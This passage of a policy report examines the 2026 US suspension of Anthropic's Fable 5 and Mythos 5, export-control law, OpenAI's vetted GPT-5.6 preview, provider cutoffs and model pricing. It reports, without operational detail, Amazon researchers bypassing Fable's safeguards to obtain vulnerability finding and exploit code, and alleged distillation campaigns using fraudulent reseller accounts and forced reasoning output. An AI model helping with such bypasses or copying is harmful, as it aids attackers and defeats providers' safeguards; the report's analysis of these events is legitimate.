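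| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Eighteen days without Fable

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), who was sending Fable a short message about once a minute that evening, lost access at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

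Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an American company may have built Fable into a tool that its foreign employees use, or into software that sends requests automatically. Anthropic would therefore have had to know who was behind each request, not just which customers were American. A log entry for this order should record both the foreign nationals whom the order excluded and the much larger group that lost access.

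On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The listed organisations reportedly included major American companies and government agencies.

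Commerce had cleared the version with fewer safeguards before the public one. That order makes sense if officials trusted the users more than the filters. It also meant that for several days only a group chosen with the government's consent had access to either version.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Fable came back the next day. Mythos returned only to a set of US organisations at first. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving other partners access, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

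### The bypass that Amazon reported

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, which was that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if every company had to withdraw models for such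 a reason, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The code makes the government's alarm easier to understand. But Anthropic also said that every model it tried could produce the same code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, removing Fable did very little to limit what attackers could do.

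Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. It says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that the department assesses such risks at CAISI. If CAISI published its assessment, outsiders could judge whether the order had a sound technical basis.

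There is still a reasonable case for stopping access before settling the technical merits, because a government can restore access but cannot undo an attack. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that this is the conservative course. The argument gets weaker as testers examine the evidence, so it supports a short suspension better than one of two and a half weeks.

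The episode ended with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much the bypass would have helped an attacker, which is disputed.

Some observers suspected that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was the real cause of the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order publicly. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

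### How export law reached users at home

An export control requires a licence before certain goods or knowledge may go to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's bureau, administers most of these controls for civilian technology with military uses.

Knowledge can reach a foreigner without leaving the country, so the rules treat sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If a company in Seattle gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa, then under these rules it has exported the code to Canada. An American citizen or permanent resident could receive the same code without a licence.

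BIS imposed the June controls through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

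The letter also did not go through the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary licence applications. Kessler told a House committee in July that no other agency had to approve the letter and that none had carried out such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

It is unclear whether using Fable counts as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies two main problems. First, the letter restricted every foreign national, but the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. Second, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but never the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to release, and it has treated cloud computing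 as a service outside its rules.

The government could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic has often warned about. The essay counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner ordinary software as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the finished program. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat dangerous answers themselves as controlled technology, but the letter named the two models, not any particular kind of answer.

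In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill suggests that existing law did not clearly cover remote use.

The legal case for barring access is strongest for people who can handle the weights, in practice some of Anthropic's foreign staff. It is much weaker for the public, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that barring those staff could have kept out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

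### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model to a small group of partners instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, so the full list may have been longer.

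According to Park's *The Federal Gate*, Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He also complained publicly about the government "picking the customers". Both remarks suggest that "shared" meant more than sending officials a list. The memo is available only second-hand, but it matches his public complaint, and he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff. A log entry should probably list both OpenAI and the government as gatekeepers.

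OpenAI said the model had not crossed the company's critical threshold for cyber risk. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete an attack by itself. OpenAI agreed to the preview because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model. The public got access the next day, 13 days after the partners. OpenAI had been ready to release it to everyone on 26 June, so the government's request accounts for the whole delay.

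For a few days at the end of June, both companies' newest models were available only to organisations that the government had approved or at least knew by name.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The June executive order also called for a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, as Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains. In mid-July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities. CNBC then reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which companies could use new AI models. Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the claim, which still rests on CNBC's unnamed sources.

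According to Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, a White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves companies' releases and said its testing and other dealings with them were voluntary. The denial does not fully answer CNBC's report that Gold Eagle would decide which partners got a model early, because approving a release means deciding whether the public gets it. The executive order already let the government choose those partners jointly with the developer. If CNBC was right, the government would have gained a veto. For now, the log entry should stay provisional.

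On 4 August, officials presented the order's still-secret review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that meeting:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national-security risk, but one source said it does not clearly define either condition.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch.
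- Several officials, rather than a single agency, conduct the review.
- Open-weight models appear to be outside it.

In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that some smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Leaving out open-weight models would also exempt the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The government couldn't recall those releases anyway once people had downloaded them.

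One reported term could reduce a developer's own advantage. During the review, the submitted model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees. If she is right, the company would have much less use of its unreleased model for up to 30 days, while the government could examine it. The phrase could instead refer to government employees, which would make it an ordinary security rule.

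The list of trusted partners was also secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that even US allies outside the process would have to guess how it worked.

### From review to "self-policing"

The administration's public emphasis changed in September, though the framework remained unpublished. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord appears to reverse the direction of the June review, because the companies would now police themselves.

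The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. None of these measures determines who may use a model. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), although Trump called it "morally binding".

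In October, Trump also created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December, officials and the signatories set their first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

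The auditors may make it easier to learn whether a model is safe, but a voluntary agreement doesn't change export law. Commerce can still try to restrict a model with another private letter, and the company would have to comply or go to court.

### Licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that frequently criticises Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to a licensing system. It says the government now sets the standards models must meet and decides who gets them early and when the public does. It also argues that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free markets, has also described the process as "de facto licensing".

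The government clearly judged both models against some standard, since Lutnick found that Mythos had "appropriate safeguards" and Fable returned only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. That standard is not publicly known, whereas an applicant for an ordinary licence can find out what the licence requires.

The claim about early access is well supported for June. The letter of 26 June gave legal permission to named organisations, and Altman said that OpenAI's customers were being approved one at a time. The evidence for later months is much weaker, because CNBC's report is unconfirmed and the partner list is secret.

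On public release, the official's denial is hard to reconcile with what Lutnick wrote on 30 June, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted by Gold, 2026, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Lutnick was lifting an emergency measure, which is different from requiring permission for every new model. But OpenAI also waited for a go-ahead on GPT-5.6, which was under no emergency measure. For later models, the review may be voluntary, as described, but outsiders can't check.

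Whether the arrangement is voluntary depends mostly on whether a developer can refuse. The executive order says its section on frontier models creates no mandatory licence. But when a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer take part, he answered, according to S&P Global, that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignored the order's pathway, and that the companies were now aware of this. Coming from an official who can restrict a developer's models, that answer makes the request hardly voluntary.

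There are two reasons for caution. First, the framework did not yet exist when Commerce restricted Fable, so Anthropic's avoiding it cannot have been the reason. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Second, no developer is known to have refused a review under the framework, so nobody has seen whether the government would carry out Kessler's threat.

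Anthropic lost Fable for about 18 days, fewer than the 30 a review can take. But the loss came after launch, when customers had already built the model into their products, and Anthropic could not know on 12 June when the order would end. Because of that uncertainty, the threat probably discourages refusal more than an 18-day loss would if its length were known in advance.

"De facto licensing" therefore describes June and early July fairly well, at least for the strongest closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less certain that the term describes a general system. It also makes the arrangement sound fairer to applicants than it was, because a licensing law normally gives them published criteria, a decision with reasons and a way to appeal.

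The Center concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but is mainly concerned about what secrecy would allow. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The restriction could have a sincere security purpose and still give one party tools the other lacks.

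### Proposed checks

Anthropic and its critics agree that a government should sometimes be able to block a model. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei argued for this power when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's objection on 12 June was to the procedure, and the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

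The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions under several checks, whatever legal authority an administration uses.

| Check | What it would require | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory process | Congress sets the grounds and procedure in advance | Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users |
| Disclosure | The government publishes the restriction and its reasons | The public read the order because Bloomberg obtained it |
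| Judicial review | A court can suspend or cancel the restriction | One customer sued; Commerce withdrew the controls a week later |
| Time limit | The restriction is temporary | It ended when Commerce chose to withdraw it |
| Congressional override | Congress can cancel it | A House committee questioned Kessler after it was over |

Disclosure would have been the easiest of these to provide. Publishing the bypass itself would have helped attackers, but Commerce could have described the threat, said what Anthropic had to do about it, and explained whether other models had the same weakness, as Just Security recommended. Anthropic is drafting a scale for such cases with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A common scale would make it harder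 to treat a flaw in one company's model as an emergency while ignoring the same flaw in another's. But the companies drafting it also sell the models, so a government would want its own experts to set the thresholds.

Courts may be too slow to help unless they can act before a full ruling. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). The order was withdrawn a week later, which left little to cancel. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic waited from March until late August for a final ruling from the San Francisco court, but the judge had temporarily blocked the government's measures much earlier (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). Customers should also be able to sue, because a developer that will soon need the government's cooperation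 for its next model has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

A time limit could end a restriction without anyone having to sue. If restrictions lapsed after 14 days unless Commerce published a finding that the danger persisted, Commerce would have had to justify the Fable order publicly by 26 June or let it end. The government could still have acted within hours on 12 June.

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act address parts of this, and the Center calls both early attempts. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would place oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Under the executive order, by contrast, the NSA director decides which models the review covers.

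The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both asked for a regular process, could afford the lawyers and testing staff it would require, while a small developer might not. A statute would make the power that Commerce improvised in June permanent, so Congress would need to write limits on that power into the same law.

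## Cutting off countries, foreign-owned firms and competitors

Providers also cut off customers without a government order. Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. Both companies relied on their own terms and contracts. They excluded customers based on location or ownership, which is at best indirect evidence of how a customer would use a model.

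Such a cutoff looks more like an exercise of control if the provider keeps serving others who pose the same danger, suddenly changes the terms after customers have come to depend on the model, or cuts off people who have no adequate substitute.

### Country lists and the 50% rule

Anthropic lists the countries and regions where people may use its models, and its terms forbid use anywhere else. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already had no access before September 2025. OpenAI keeps a similar list, which did not include China, but developers there could often reach its API until July 2024, when OpenAI began to block their traffic. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese providers quickly offered free usage to developers who switched, so the blocked developers had a substitute, though probably a weaker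 one at the time.

A list of countries leaves a loophole, because a Chinese company can set up a subsidiary abroad and buy access there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed it by barring any organisation controlled from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The ban includes any entity in which companies from such regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. An outside commentator told AFP that no major US AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before (Daily Tribune, 2025).

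Indirect ownership can be hard to judge. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a German robot maker. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36% of the robot maker, below the 50% threshold. But it can outvote the other owners at both levels, and the rule covers control as well as majority ownership, so Anthropic would probably refuse the German firm. The rule has no test for control below 50%, which leaves such cases to Anthropic's judgment.

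Anthropic's main reason is that the law in countries like China can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want. If so, a change of owner can create a real danger, because a subsidiary that could refuse such a demand may come under a parent that can't. Anthropic also says that these companies could use its models to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, which is a concern about market share. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the ban would affect Anthropic's revenue, so short-term profit is a poor explanation for the ban, and a wish to hold back future rivals might be a better one.

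Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as in force in late November 2026, make the list of supported regions part of every commercial contract. A separate clause forbids access that US export or sanctions law prohibits, so a customer can break Anthropic's rules without breaking US law.

### Why resellers get through

Anthropic has several ways to check whether a customer is eligible, and a reseller can defeat each of them.

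| Check | What Anthropic requires | What a reseller does |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The user is physically in a supported region | Sends the requests from a permitted country |
| Payment | The card's billing address matches its country of origin, which must be a supported one | Pays with its own card |
| Identity | A physical photo ID and sometimes a selfie | Has an eligible person open the account |
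| Ownership | The customer answers reasonable questions about its identity and use | Signs up through a company with local owners |

All these checks examine the account holder. A developer in Beijing who buys from a reseller never has to show Anthropic a card or a passport. Anthropic bans accounts created from an unsupported location, though a banned user can appeal. A large reseller can open another account after a ban.

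One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed requests meant to copy a model with ordinary customers' requests to make the copying harder to detect, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic also says that the Chinese developer MiniMax sold access to American models through an undisclosed shell company. A company can also get a model's answers without an account by buying transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic says another Chinese developer, SenseTime, did with Claude's.

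A country ban works best against people who obey it or can't afford a reseller. A large AI developer can get around it with some expense and inconvenience, but a small Chinese firm that follows the rules loses access to the model. The ban still has some value against the large developer, which has to use false accounts that leave traces.

### What Anthropic says Chinese developers copied

In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese developers three times of training their models on Claude's answers. The figures come from its February post, a June letter to US senators and a September report. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) covers the September report developer by developer.

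| Accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| June | Alibaba | nearly 29 million | April–June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July |
| September | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May–July |
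| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June–July |

According to the September report, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on the results. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's.

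Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific, and ordinary customers would have little reason to behave this way. But the February post gives only descriptions and totals, which outsiders can't check without the underlying logs.

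The two sets of figures for Alibaba are also hard to compare. In June, Anthropic counted 25,000 accounts, with about 1,160 exchanges each. In September, it counted just over 3,500 accounts, with roughly 43,000 exchanges each, for a period that overlaps with the first. It was probably counting different groups of accounts. The figures are better recorded separately than added together.

According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, naming six Chinese developers that they said had been mining American models since 2024. The alert makes the accusations more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the American companies.

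The three developers accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that distillation is a widely used technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, but that doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts, if the developers used them.

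The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. Anthropic says those models' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. To test this, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare them. Only the accused developers have the data to do that properly.

### Whether copying justifies blocking a whole country

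If the accusations are true, Anthropic has good reason to refuse to serve the developers it named. The accusations are a much weaker reason to refuse a Chinese-owned hospital or shipping company, which has no AI model to train. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers in any country to train a competing model.

Anthropic can argue that it cannot reliably tell which customers would pass their access on. Its September report describes a user, whom Anthropic judged probably linked to the Chinese military, asking Kimi whether a person tracked across hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. The request was among those that reached Claude, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The case makes Anthropic's fear of military use more plausible, but it happened while both the country ban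 and the ownership ban were in force.

Safeguards on specific abilities may be more effective than blocking countries or companies. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first targeted Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences harder to break and switched to the older Opus 4.6. Fable's safeguards apply to every user, so they also work against someone using a false address.

Anthropic argues on safety grounds that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if the copy's developer publishes the weights. But published weights can also end exclusive control, so preventing distillation would both keep dangerous abilities from spreading and preserve the American companies' lead. Anthropic is open about the second aim in its February post, which says that copying undermines export controls designed to maintain that lead.

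### Windsurf, Cursor and the ban on rival products

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", to train rival models or to resell access, unless Anthropic approves. This rule is broad for a general-purpose model, because Anthropic sells tools for coding, security and office work and so competes with many software companies. The same terms also allow customers to power their own products with Claude. Anthropic therefore has a lot of room to decide who counts as a competitor.

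It can also end a standard contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. If it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the rules, it can suspend access immediately, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A customer who objects may have to spend 45 days trying to settle the dispute before arbitration can start. For a customer given 30 days' notice, that could be 15 days after access ends, though the customer could ask a court for an urgent order in the meantime.

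In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool that offered Claude to its users, less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to the model. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

The reported sale to OpenAI didn't make Windsurf's users more dangerous, since they were writing the same software as before. Cursor, a similar tool that OpenAI was not buying, kept its access to Claude. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access. Competition explains these events well, and Anthropic hardly claimed otherwise.

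The Cursor case is less clear. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's contract on 12 November and would not supply its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed.

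OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. This evidence is about the specific new owner, so it is a better reason than a general suspicion of rivals. The new owner also trains competing models and might have wanted to train them on OpenAI's answers.

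But that risk existed before the purchase. By June, SpaceX's AI division had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI was still supplying Cursor at the time. The danger from Cursor's users didn't change either. They could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool with their own API keys, so a criminal among them would have lost almost no access. The market research firm IDC concluded in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

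OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, then reversed its decision to cut off Cursor on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and also gets Astra. The new agreement includes stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, but the companies have not published the details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain the reversal, and repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed suggestion that it wanted more revenue before going public.

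SpaceX still owned the tool in December, so SpaceX's ownership alone can't have made it unsafe to supply. Either the new protections solved the problem or OpenAI decided the business was worth the risk. If the protections solved it, OpenAI never needed a complete cutoff, although threatening one may have helped it get those protections.

### Countries that depend on American models

The US government can restrict every American provider, so a country whose banks, hospitals and security agencies all rely on American models has fewer options than most programmers, who can switch to another coding tool.

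The June order showed that allied users could lose a frontier model overnight. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel argues that a few people in Washington and Silicon Valley increasingly decide who gets access, as a matter of national security and on terms that outsiders can't see. She thinks labels such as "trusted partner" may reflect political preference rather than a defined level of access, and she wants published criteria for who qualifies.

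In *Cut Off*, an essay on countries without a frontier developer, Leicht expects these countries' access to narrow even if nobody intends to exclude them. He thinks developers will vet customers more strictly because of misuse and distillation. Developers also need scarce chips to serve each additional user, so foreign buyers have less bargaining power than they had with ordinary software. Once the US government controls access for security reasons, he expects it to use that control in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

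Leicht's forecast has been partly right. Developers still vet users of their most permissive cyber tools, but Fable, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon all went on general sale abroad. Apart from the suspension of Fable, foreign customers have so far mostly faced delays and missing capabilities.

Defenders of vetted access can also point out that it includes allies. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on 2 June came from countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The list came from one unnamed person who spoke to the Financial Times. It has 14 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America.

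Admission to Glasswing gave these organisations real help but did not guarantee continued access, and they lost Mythos ten days later because of the export-control order. An ally with good access today can therefore still depend entirely on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington to keep it.

Some governments and companies are looking for substitutes. RUSI describes a British group, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock, that plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. It also describes regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. A domestic model is safe from a foreign cutoff only if its owner has enough chips and can keep it up to date. It may be good enough for local languages and office work long before it can find flaws in a power company's software.

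Chinese open-weight models are available sooner. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A country that relies on Qwen can keep using the copies it has downloaded, but it still depends on Alibaba for improvements, and Alibaba can decide not to publish its next model. RUSI says that closed models keep an advantage in the most advanced exploit work, the area where restrictions are tightest.

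Leicht proposes that allies bargain for access instead. A country could offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres on its territory in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier models, and cut the power if the companies broke the agreement. This would give the companies a financial reason to keep their promise and to lobby Washington against new restrictions, but they would still have to obey American law. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but a court case could easily take longer than the 18 days for which Fable was unavailable.

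## Price, usage limits and who can afford the strongest models

Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms may buy access to Fable 5.2, but a very large job can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A high price can therefore keep people out without a ban or an application form. It is easier to get around than a refusal, because a buyer who finds more money or a cheaper seller doesn't need the gatekeeper's consent.

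### What counts as price discrimination

Price discrimination means charging different buyers different prices for the same thing, for reasons other than cost. For example, a developer is price discriminating if it charges a hospital $8 and a rival software company $16 for identical use of a model when both cost the same to serve.

Charging everyone the same high price is not discrimination, even if few can afford it. A volume discount isn't either, provided that every large buyer can get it and it only passes on what the seller saves by serving one big customer instead of many small ones. A seller that is short of chips may instead ration use, keeping its price the same but limiting how much each customer can use.

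Most price differences on Anthropic's list depend on the service a buyer chooses, and every buyer has the same options. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Fable 5.2 costs 10% more to run only in the United States, twice as much in a faster mode, and half as much for work that can wait.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from 31 August, lists no special rate for vetted customers, apart from a small difference on Amazon's cloud. Mythos 5 was available there only with regional processing, at a 10% surcharge, while Fable 5 customers could choose the cheaper global option.

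Any discrimination is more likely to be in private contracts. Anthropic's price documentation mentions negotiated discounts and private offers, and the company's plan comparison lists incentives for enterprise customers who commit to spending a certain amount. Outsiders can see that these deals exist, but not who gets them or whether similar companies pay the same.

### From $25 to $8

Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text. A typical web page is about 2,500 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the price of Mythos Preview for vetted defenders as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, cost $5 and $25. The ratio of the restricted model's price to the public model's price was therefore 5, and it had fallen to 1 by June.

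An AI agent working on a long job rereads the same files many times. Anthropic charges much less for this repeated ("cached") input than for new input. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic kept its base price the same but cut the cached price by 75%, an important saving for long jobs.

A real project gives realistic proportions for such a job. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, into another programming language. Willison (2026) gives the totals as 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million of output and 72 billion of cached input. Few customers need anything that large, so the table assumes a task one-thousandth the size:

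cost = 5.9 × input price + 0.69 × output price + 72 × cached price

| Model and date (2026) | Input | Output | Cached input | Assumed task | Whole Bun project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | $25 | $125 | $2.50 (inferred) | $414 | $413,750 |
| Mythos 5, June | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $166 | $165,500 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $112 | $111,500 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $89 | $89,200 |

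The June figure for the whole project agrees with the estimate of around $165,000 that Willison reports. Between April and November, the list price fell by a factor of 3.1 (25 ÷ 8), but the cost of the task fell by a factor of 4.6. The 4.6 figure depends on the table's cached price for Mythos Preview, which is inferred from Anthropic's usual rate for older models, a tenth of the input price.

The table also uses the same number of tokens for every model, though actual use probably differs. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that on a test of realistic coding work, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting and $44.70 at maximum effort. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at maximum effort it cost $12.82 per task and scored nearly the same as Fable 5.2 at "high". A customer's choice of settings can therefore change the bill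 more than seven months of price cuts did.

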